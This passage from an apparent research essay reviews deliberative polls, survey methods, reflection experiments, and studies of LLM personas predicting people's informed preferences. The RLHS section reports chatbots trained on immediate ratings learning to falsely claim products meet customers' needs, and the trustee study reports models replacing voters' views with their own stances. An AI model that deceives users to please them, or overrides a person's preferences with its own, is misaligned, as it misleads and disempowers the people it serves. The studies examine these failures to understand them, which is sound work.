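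Agreement between routes can also be misleading. If Ruth reads a briefing that a chatbot wrote, discusses it with the same chatbot and then asks the chatbot to argue against her, all three routes may end at the water company because the chatbot is biased towards jobs near home. A simulated Ruth might give the same answer on every route because most of the text the model is given does not affect its answer. To test convergence properly, researchers need routes that do not share a source of bias. They also need evidence that the procedure can change preferences at all, for example that it shifts them towards the other job when the facts favour it.

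Either hypothesis could fail only in part. Suppose a simulated Ruth is given five facts in each of the 120 possible orders. She decides to leave her present job every time, but she picks the consultancy in 70 of the orders and the water company in 50. There would then be no single answer to which offer she would accept if informed, but the simulation would still predict that she would leave.

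## Experiments that inform people, make them reflect or show them their inconsistencies

Researchers have to check predictions about a simulated Ruth against what real people do. They can use the results of experiments that political scientists, psychologists and economists began running long before language models could play a persona. These experiments gave people more information, gave them more time to think or showed them their own contradictions. They also show how hard it is to improve one condition without changing others.

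### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens, gives them a good opportunity to consider an issue, and surveys them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. It has five steps:

1. The organizers draw a sample that resembles the population and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members disagree about the issue checks it for accuracy and balance.
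3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organizers assign them at random. A moderator brings out the arguments on each side without revealing a view of their own.
4. Each group agrees on questions, and experts with opposing views answer them in front of all the participants.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private.

The groups do not vote or try to reach a consensus, so people can change their minds, or refuse to, without telling anyone. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions. South Korea used a poll of this kind in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the results of such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people.

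Deliberative polls improve several conditions at once. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) explains that they don't simply hand out information because, when earlier polls separated the parts of the procedure, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The results of a full poll therefore show what people think after reading, listening to experts and arguing with strangers, rather than the effect of information alone.

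### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States travelled to Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. Over a long weekend they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in fixed groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after, as did a control group of 844.

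Fishkin and colleagues classify 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans began at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. Some of the largest shifts were on these proposals:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
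| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
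| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group changed very little. The researchers count 20 as significant compared with the control group. People who start at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so careless answers the second time could make some of them seem to have moderated. The comparison with the control group allows for this, and the parties' most extreme members still moved closer together on all 26 proposals.

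Two parties can converge on a mistake, so less disagreement does not necessarily mean better judgment. Some of the shifts look like responses to reasons. Democrats who became less supportive of the expensive proposals mentioned the national debt, and participants from different regions pointed out that a single minimum wage ignores differences in local conditions. The shifts on immigration are harder to interpret. The sample included no undocumented immigrants, because they cannot register to vote, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose situations came up in discussion. A Republican who heard about them may have learned something about how the policy works, but may also have been moved by one vivid case that was not typical.

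He may simply have come to like the people in his group. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Private questionnaires remove the pressure to agree in public, but people can still give extra weight to the opinions of someone they have eaten with for three days.

Most of the change did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined the answers on the polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group,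 the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear, although the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote a year later.

Fishkin and colleagues do not think this reversal undermines deliberative polls as a way of consulting the public. The aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. For a theory of idealized preferences, the reversal is ambiguous. If the participants forgot the arguments, their views at the end of the weekend were better informed than their July views. But if the influence of likeable companions wore off, the July views may be more truly their own. One could partly separate these explanations by testing in July whether those who had reverted could still state the arguments that had persuaded them.

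### Reasons, anecdotes and noise in group discussion

Averages can hide a lot of individual change. If everyone in a group moves halfway towards the group's average, their order from most enthusiastic to most sceptical stays the same. If some enthusiasts become sceptics and some sceptics become enthusiasts, the order changes, even though the average and the spread may not. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this second pattern opinion mixing. They regard it as a sign that people reconsidered their positions, whereas the first pattern could be mere conformity.

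They measure mixing with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of participants:

tau = (pairs in the same order before and after − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means that nobody changed places, and a tau of 0 means that half of the pairs switched order. The data come from two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on AI chatbots, had 1,529. Tau was lower among people who had deliberated than in the control groups on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

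The effect is consistent but small. The median tau in 2022 was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. With ties broken at random, about 37.6% of pairs changed order after deliberation, compared with about 35.2% when people just answered the same question twice. Most of the reordering therefore happens even without deliberation, and much of it is probably noise. The extra 2.4 percentage points could reflect reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but tau would also fall if the series of discussions tired people and they answered less carefully.

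The same researchers analysed transcripts from a third poll, which involved 617 people at American colleges and universities in 2021, to find out what accompanies a change of opinion. They had language models rate 6,232 statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether the statement justified its point, and whether it added anything new. They compared the ratings with the change in each group's average opinion on a 0–10 scale, allowing for the group's initial opinion and the length of the discussion.

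Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved towards it. A one-point difference in average support, the distance from neutral to fully supportive, was associated with a shift of 1.6 points. The association was stronger in groups whose members justified their statements more, including among participants who said nothing about the proposal. New ideas had no detectable effect of this kind.

This seems to support the hope that deliberation works through reasons, but the measure of justification is loose. It was based on whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A moving story about a cousin would score well whether or not the cousin's case was typical, so a high score doesn't distinguish evidence from vivid detail that can mislead. The poll also had no control group, and nobody assigned groups to hear better or worse justifications. Some participants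 may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already changed their minds, rather than changing their minds because of the justifications they heard.

### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

A deliberative poll is expensive and reaches a few hundred or a few thousand people. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus used a cheaper method, which needs only an ordinary survey, to estimate what the public would think if everyone knew as much about politics as the best-informed respondents.

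Suppose a town surveys 1,000 voters about a plan to build flats and gives them a short quiz on local politics. Of the 600 renters, 100 do well on the quiz, and 70% of these well-informed renters support the plan, compared with 40% of the other 500. Of the 400 homeowners, 300 do well, and 30% of these well-informed owners support the plan, compared with 40% of the other 100. Overall, 400 of the 1,000 voters, or 40%, support it.

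Support among the well-informed is also 40%, because most of them are owners, so asking only them would not help. The method instead predicts that uninformed renters would come to think like informed renters, and uninformed owners like informed owners. Support would then be 70% of the 600 renters plus 30% of the 400 owners, or 540 people (54%).

Real surveys record age, income, education, religion and much else, so there are too few people in each combination to compare them directly. Researchers use a regression, a formula fitted to all the answers at once. For the town, it would be:

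support = 40% + 30 points if informed − 40 points if informed and an owner

The last term is an interaction, which allows information to shift opinion in different directions in different groups. After fitting the formula, researchers set every respondent's knowledge to the maximum, keep the other characteristics unchanged, and average the predictions. Althaus applied this method to American election surveys and found that the estimates often differed from the opinions people expressed.

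The method assumes that uninformed renters would think like informed ones if they knew as much, which may be false. People may follow politics because they are more ambitious, anxious or partisan, and those traits, rather than the facts they know, could explain their opinions. Nobody in the survey is fully informed, so the method can only estimate what renters would think if they had the knowledge the quiz measured.

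Martin Gilens's *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) showed that this last limitation matters, because people who know a lot about politics in general are often ignorant of the facts that bear on a particular policy. In one of his experiments, telling people that crime had been falling reduced their support for spending more on prisons. Experiments like this avoid the problem of hidden traits because they change what people know instead of comparing people who already differ. However, each covers only a fact or two.

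A language model that plays an informed persona relies on a similar assumption. It predicts what Ruth would want from what it has learned about people like her, some of whom knew more than she does. It can use a much richer description than a regression can, but it too may mistake the attitudes of people who tend to be informed for the effects of information.

### More time and stronger arguments

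Experiments on reflection usually keep the facts fixed and change how long people think or what they do before answering. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people a story about a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, using contraception. Some participants read a strong argument that this was acceptable because disgust at incest evolved to protect offspring from a danger that contraception removes. Others read a weak argument. The strength of the argument made little difference when participants had to answer at once, but when they had to wait two minutes, those who had read the strong argument judged the siblings less harshly than those who had read the weak one.

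This design is promising because it tests whether reflection makes people more sensitive to the quality of arguments without assuming that either verdict is right. But the researchers had to decide which argument was stronger, and a single unusual story is weak evidence about moral judgment in general.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training and reflection remove irrelevant influences on moral judgment. They gave philosophers and other academics moral dilemmas in different orders, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. They also described the same choice in terms of either how many people would be saved or how many would die. They told some participants to take their time and to think about how they would answer if the case were worded differently.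 The order and the wording affected the philosophers' answers about as much as the other academics', even among philosophers who had been told to reflect.

This is direct evidence against order independence for moral judgments, at least after brief reflection. It does not show that the order effects would survive a month of work on the same cases, which is closer to what Rawls meant by reflective equilibrium.

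Economists have studied reflection with gambles, comparing people's choices with expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) review these experiments in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. Just repeating the same choices tends to bring people closer to the theory, although in some experiments only if they see how the gambles turn out. Breig and Feldman, for example, had participants make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency with the theory, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761.

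Asking people to write down their reasons has had mixed results. In one experiment it eliminated the effect of describing outcomes as lives lost rather than lives saved, and in three others it only reduced the effect. Benjamin and colleagues add that explaining their reasoning can make people worse at some tasks, including puzzles that depend on sudden insight. Experimenters therefore can't assume that more explicit reasoning always brings people closer to their idealized preferences.

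### Showing people that their choices conflict

Most experiments on reflection leave people to notice their own inconsistencies, but Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, point them out. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six rules of rational choice. One was transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. Under another, someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is no longer available. A third, dominance, requires choosing the lottery that offers better chances of winning larger amounts.

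Participants in the experiment first decided, for each rule, whether they wanted a choice made for them according to the rule or wanted to choose themselves. They then made 33 choices among lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Finally, the computer showed them each case in which they had broken a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any decision in the experiment could determine their pay.

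On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule. Only about 10% selected the researchers' opposite rules, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. But participants who selected a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table shows what participants did when they saw a conflict. The last two rows come from a shorter online experiment with 500 people on one rule, independence. Under this rule, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a lottery that mixes A with C to one that mixes B with C in the same proportions.

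| Rule they had selected and broken | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six standard rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| The opposite rules (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471 conflicts) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| The opposite of independence, online (216 conflicts) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

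Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the first row that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Participants were much less willing to change their choices to fit an absurd rule (second row), which supports this conclusion. The online results are a reason for caution, because people who had selected independence responded to conflicts in almost exactly the same way as people who had selected its opposite. Some of them were probably following whichever rule was on the screen.

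The averages also hide large differences between rules. In the laboratory, participants changed their choices to follow the rule in 66% of conflicts with transitivity but only 29% of those with dominance, although dominance was the most popular rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about unavailable options. They find that people treat violations as mistakes only for that rule and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognize that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone shows them.

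Another explanation is that people sometimes have a reason to break a rule, and the experiment hides it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give the following example. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the two lotteries pay according to where it falls:

| Chance of the draw | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
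| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% in Lottery 2, so dominance favours Lottery 1. But Lottery 1 may pay nothing on a draw where Lottery 2 would have paid €30, and a person who hates that kind of regret might knowingly choose Lottery 2.

Herweg and colleagues displayed the lotteries so that participants could see such comparisons. They left out the absurd rules, which might have made the standard ones look better than they are, and let everyone reconsider, including people who had not selected a rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed the choices and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. These proportions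 are not directly comparable with Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because the two teams used different lotteries and definitions. Still, whether people want to be consistent seems to depend a good deal on whether they can see what they would have to give up.

Benjamin and colleagues present no rules in their experiment, which they explicitly connect with theories like Railton's. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and described the same investments in several ways. For example, one version showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed only the overall chances. If a student chose differently in the two versions, the computer displayed both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. It also asked about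 some pairs of choices that already agreed, to see how often people change their answers merely because someone questions them.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, revisions removed 46% of the inconsistencies that the computer pointed out. Students changed choices that already agreed only 2% of the time. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies between versions fell from 22% of those possible to 8%, and circular preferences fell from 38% to 5%.

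The revised choices were also modestly more stable across the two sessions than the original ones. The students' first answers in the two sessions agreed 68% of the time, and their final answers agreed 72% of the time. For students who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, the figures were 73% and 78%. This suggests that the students were moving towards a settled preference, and not only changing their answers to satisfy the experimenter. But more than a fifth of the final choices still differed between sessions.

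The students' own explanations for revising a choice are also mixed. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as signs of better understanding, but the second answer also fits Railton's worry that reflecting on a preference can alter it. The researchers acknowledge that their wording may have nudged students towards consistency, because they told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another.

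One kind of inconsistency did not decline, occurring in 14% of possible cases at both the beginning and the end. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe alternative. According to the theory, this should not have mattered, because the alternative was no longer available. The students may have failed to see the conflict, or they may care about what they gave up. If they do care, a procedure that made their choices consistent would remove part of what they want.

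## Using models to predict what people prefer and would prefer if informed

A model usually can't predict what Ruth would want if she were informed unless it can predict what she wants now and how new facts would change that. If it cannot predict her present choices, we have little reason to trust its predictions of what she would choose if better informed. Harsanyi's patient with pneumonia is an exception, because nearly everyone in his position wants to recover. Ruth's case is harder, because accountants who know the same facts about weekends and rent can still prefer different jobs.

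### Choosing between life stories

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested predictions of present preferences between whole lives. They started from 28 stories, each describing a fictional person's work, family, hobbies, income and death in a few paragraphs. They randomly varied the income and age at death, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. A sample of 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, read pairs of these stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American. The human results were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training.

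Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (0.36), so its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A model can match people's preferences more often than they match each other's, without any information about individuals, by always predicting the more popular choice. Suppose that 80 of 100 people would rather live the life of a village doctor than that of a touring musician. Two of them picked at random agree about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts the doctor is right about 80% of them, but wrong about all 20 who would rather be the musician.

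People's answers also contain noise. When participants saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they chose the same life 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues use these figures to separate noise from real disagreement, assuming that people either follow their true preference or answer at random. They estimate that people answer at random 30% of the time, and that in an average pair 80% truly prefer one life and 20% the other. Even a model that always predicted the majority's preference correctly would then reach a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39. GPT-5.4 came close, and the researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first.

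They also told the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk, hardship and long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved its predictions. They acknowledge that their study cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

Reasoning did not bring the model closer to people in every respect. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, it gave a long life, relative to income, about 45% more weight than the participants did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it gave a long life more than twice as much weight as they did, which is probably not due to chance. Reasoning may simply have made the model concentrate on whatever stood out in the stories. Nothing in the experiment favors the more complicated explanation that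 the model had found what people would want after reflection. A model's departure from people's present preferences is not by itself evidence that it has idealized them.

Average preferences can also be a poor guide to what individuals prefer. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares rankings of language models based on many users' pooled preferences with rankings based on each user's own. The average correlation between the individual and pooled rankings is only 0.04 with one common scoring method but 0.43 with another, so some of the apparent disagreement probably comes from the scoring.

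### Digital twins of individuals

A digital twin is a persona that represents one real person in detail. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made twins of 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They built each twin by putting all of the person's answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total, in which the people and their twins answered the same questions, such as how likely they were to apply for a certain job or share a certain article.

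The researchers compared the twins with simpler personas and with random answers:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who do so too. Two methods can be equally accurate even if only one captures these differences between people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds answer 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point for both methods, but only the full twins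 put the two people in the right order.

The 500 answers therefore helped the model somewhat to tell people apart, but barely helped it predict what a given person would say. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about anyone than to those of the people they represented. An experimenter who gives a simulated Ruth the facts may mostly be observing how the underlying model responds to them.

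Results from an earlier paper, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the 500 questions, had seemed more encouraging. Its twins predicted people's answers with 71.72% accuracy, which is 87.67% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones. But as Peng and colleagues point out, that test did not compare the twins with demographic personas, and it used well-known experiments that might have been in the model's training data.

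Better models may not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any method was 0.232. They also gave the same 500 answers to a conventional statistical program, which had the advantage of learning from up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may contain little information about how a person will respond to something new.

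The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes, and adding an irrelevant option did not sway their choices, though it typically sways people's. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of the twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans", and think they may be more useful as well-informed advisors than as copies of people.

This sounds much like an ideal advisor, but the twins also differed from people in ways that better information would not obviously explain. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They were not consistently rational either. They tended to stick with the default option in a classic experiment, as people do, but not in a newly designed one, so in the classic experiment they may have been repeating a published result.

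A simulation that starts with information the real person lacks will also predict too small a change in preference. For example, if the simulated Ruth allows for high rents before anyone mentions them, her first answer is already partly informed. An experimenter can look for this problem by quizzing the simulation beforehand and checking whether it makes the same mistakes as the real Ruth.

### Voting for what would benefit a person

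In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models to consider more than people's present preferences. In political theory, a delegate votes as the people she represents would vote, and a trustee votes for what she judges to be in their interest. The researchers had a model write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then four models vote on behalf of each. Experts largely agree on five of the issues, including vaccination and carbon emissions, while ten others, including abortion and immigration, are contested.

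As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good it would be for the person, from 0 to 100, if the proposal passed and if it failed, in both the short and the long term. The researchers combined these scores with a formula, in which *w* is the weight on the short term:

value = *w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score

They counted a vote in favour if passing had the higher value. (In another version, the model scored six periods of five years, and the researchers gave later periods less weight.)

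Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Anthropic's Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave these scores:

| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal passes | 55 | 70 |
| The proposal fails | 75 | 50 |

Maria's trustee votes no if only the short term counts and yes if only the long term counts. The two outcomes tie at 62.5 when *w* is one half, so the vote depends on how much weight the researchers give the long term.

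As the delegate of Margaret, a Republican in poor health, OpenAI's GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it gave passing the higher score in both the short term (85 to 50) and the long term (90 to 40), so the weight on each makes no difference to the result. The votes differ because the researchers asked how Margaret would vote in the first case and what would benefit her in the second. The trustee prompt relies on the model's own view of what benefits people, not on what Margaret would want if informed, so it breaks Greaves and Lederman's restriction on idealizing conditions.

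On the settled issues, trustees that emphasized the long term generally moved closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100%. On the contested issues, they moved towards the model's own stance, which the researchers had found by asking each model for its opinion without mentioning a voter:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's stance | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
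|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Among Republicans, the share of votes on contested issues that matched the model's stance rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while among Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%.

A trustee that replaced the voter's opinion with the model's could produce both the apparent good judgment on settled issues and the apparent bias on contested ones. On the settled issues, the models' own stances already matched the experts' in 39 of 40 cases, so this substitution would also have moved the trustee towards the experts. To tell substitution from good judgment, researchers would need issues on which the model's stance differs from the experts'.

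Some of the trustees' votes were also inconsistent. GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Because the voters are imaginary, nobody can ask Maria whether Claude predicted her vote correctly, or whether she would accept its reasons for overruling her.

### Judging advice after seeing the consequences

Researchers can ask the person who made a choice whether it was good, once she knows how it turned out, instead of asking experts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chatbot training in *RLHS*. Developers commonly have people compare a chatbot's answers, then train it to give more answers like the preferred ones. Liang and colleagues argue that if people judge the answers at the end of the conversation, the training rewards the chatbot for raising their hopes. For example, a customer who wants a television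 with 8K resolution will be pleased if the chatbot falsely says that a certain set has it, and she won't discover the error until after she has bought the set.

In their alternative, called hindsight simulation, a model predicts what the customer would do after the conversation and what would happen next. The judge sees these consequences before comparing the answers. In the main training, another language model played the customer, simulated the consequences and acted as the judge, so no people took part. The researchers trained one version of a small chatbot on immediate judgments and another on judgments made in hindsight.

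They then tested both versions on 200 people in a simulated online shop. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

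| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Utility here is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $400 when the cheapest suitable product costs $300 scores 0.75.

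In the first row, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so their satisfaction with the advice said little about its quality. The utility scores are more convincing than the trustees' agreement with experts because they depend on whether people got what they were looking for, rather than on anyone's opinion of what they should want.

But the researchers had told the participants what to look for, so the experiment tests whether advice helps people satisfy a given want, not whether they would still have that want if they were better informed. A customer might stop caring about 8K if she learned that she could not see the difference from her sofa. Also, only participants who bought something learned the consequences of their choice, so those who bought nothing could not regret missing a suitable product.

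Accurately simulating Ruth's next ten years at each firm would be far harder than simulating the unpacking of a television. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because nothing the chatbot says affects those errors. But the errors could still mislead Ruth. If the simulation made every consultancy look gloomier than it is, she would reject the job for reasons that don't exist.

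### Values and surface preferences

Even a model that predicts all of a person's present choices may be wrong about the reasons for them. Suppose Ruth has always picked the employer that offered both the most pay and the most prestige. "Ruth wants money" and "Ruth wants prestige" fit her record equally well. But if she learns that rent will use up the extra pay at her preferred employer, the first explanation predicts that she will lose interest in the job, and the second predicts that she will still want it. More choices of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, so a researcher would have to offer her a choice between a well-paid job at an obscure firm and a badly paid one at a famous firm.

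Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, used this kind of test on nine language models. They distinguish deep values, such as justice and avoiding harm, which people endorse on reflection, from shallow preferences, such as a liking for formal language. A model first sees a user make several choices in which one value always goes with one surface feature. It then has to predict a choice in which the researchers have swapped the features:

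| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices (the user always picks option 1) | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language |
| New choice | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

A model that predicts option 1 in the new choice has carried over the value, and one that predicts option 2 has carried over the surface feature. The researchers built 400 combinations of values, features and settings. For each combination, they showed the model 5, 20 or 40 earlier choices and then asked it ten test questions.

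On average, the models carried over the value only 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All nine scored below chance, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Seeing more of the user's choices made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the average fell to 25%, perhaps because the models' reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them outright to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%. (The newest of these models date from April 2025, so current ones may do better.)

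It is less clear that a low score is a mistake. The user's earlier choices support both explanations equally, and someone who has picked formal language 40 times out of 40 may really care about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. Their scoring assumes that values should usually outweigh surface preferences. This is plausible when the feature is a style of writing, but a strict subjectivist would want the user to confirm it.

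The results still matter for predicting informed preferences. Models could match values accurately when the researchers stated which values the options expressed, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from someone's choices. A researcher could avoid this difficulty by writing Ruth's values into her persona. But someone would have to know those values already, and Ruth herself is unsure whether she wants to impress her friends.

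### Checking predictions about someone who doesn't exist

Researchers cannot directly check a model's prediction of what a person would prefer if informed, because there is no record of that person's informed preferences. Althaus's regression estimates have the same problem. Researchers have to check against a substitute, and any substitute can give the wrong answer.

Experts know more than most people about the facts, but not about what each person cares about. Most economists favour low tariffs because of their effects on the whole economy. A steelworker who would lose his job without a tariff might still want one, however much economics he learned. A trustee that votes for low tariffs on his behalf, as the experts would, may be wrong about what he would want if informed. Fulay and colleagues also note that expert consensus can change, in which case a model that matched the old consensus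 perfectly would have been wrong.

Later regret comes from the person herself, but like disappointment it can have causes unrelated to her judgment. Its absence can also mislead. Ruth might choose the consultancy in ignorance and never regret it, because she doesn't find out what the water company would have been like, or because ten years in the job have changed what she values. If a model simulates the regret, someone would still have to verify that prediction.

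*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks on simulated opinions that do not require large amounts of human data. The first is whether the opinions are logically consistent, and the second is whether they match what people with a stake in the results expect. None of the nine models tested on a task related to fact-checking and content moderation fully passed. The consistency check would have caught GPT-4o mini voting for both high and low tariffs. The second check is riskier because informed preferences may be surprising, and an experimenter could discard every simulation that conflicts with her expectations.

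A narrower prediction avoids most of these problems. Suppose a researcher has a list of twelve facts about two employers. She asks 500 real applicants which job they want, and has a model predict how each would answer after reading the list. She then gives the list to a random half and asks everyone again. The results are evidence that the model can predict differences between individuals only if it does better than a baseline that treats everyone as equally likely to change their mind. Researchers can similarly use the results of deliberative polls to check whether personas change their views as people do.

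## Simulated deliberations checked against real deliberative polls

Deliberative polls record how participants' opinions changed. Researchers can simulate a deliberation among personas of those participants and compare the simulated opinion changes with the real ones. This is the most direct check available on a simulated idealization, although people are still far from fully informed after a weekend of deliberation.

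A simulation can fail because a persona starts from a different opinion than the person it represents, or because its opinion changes differently. Suppose the real Ruth rates the consultancy 8 out of 10 before a briefing and 5 afterwards. A simulated Ruth who answers 5 both times matches the final rating but misses the three-point drop. One who goes from 6 to 3 reproduces the drop, although both ratings are wrong.

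### Proposals to replace or preview citizen deliberation

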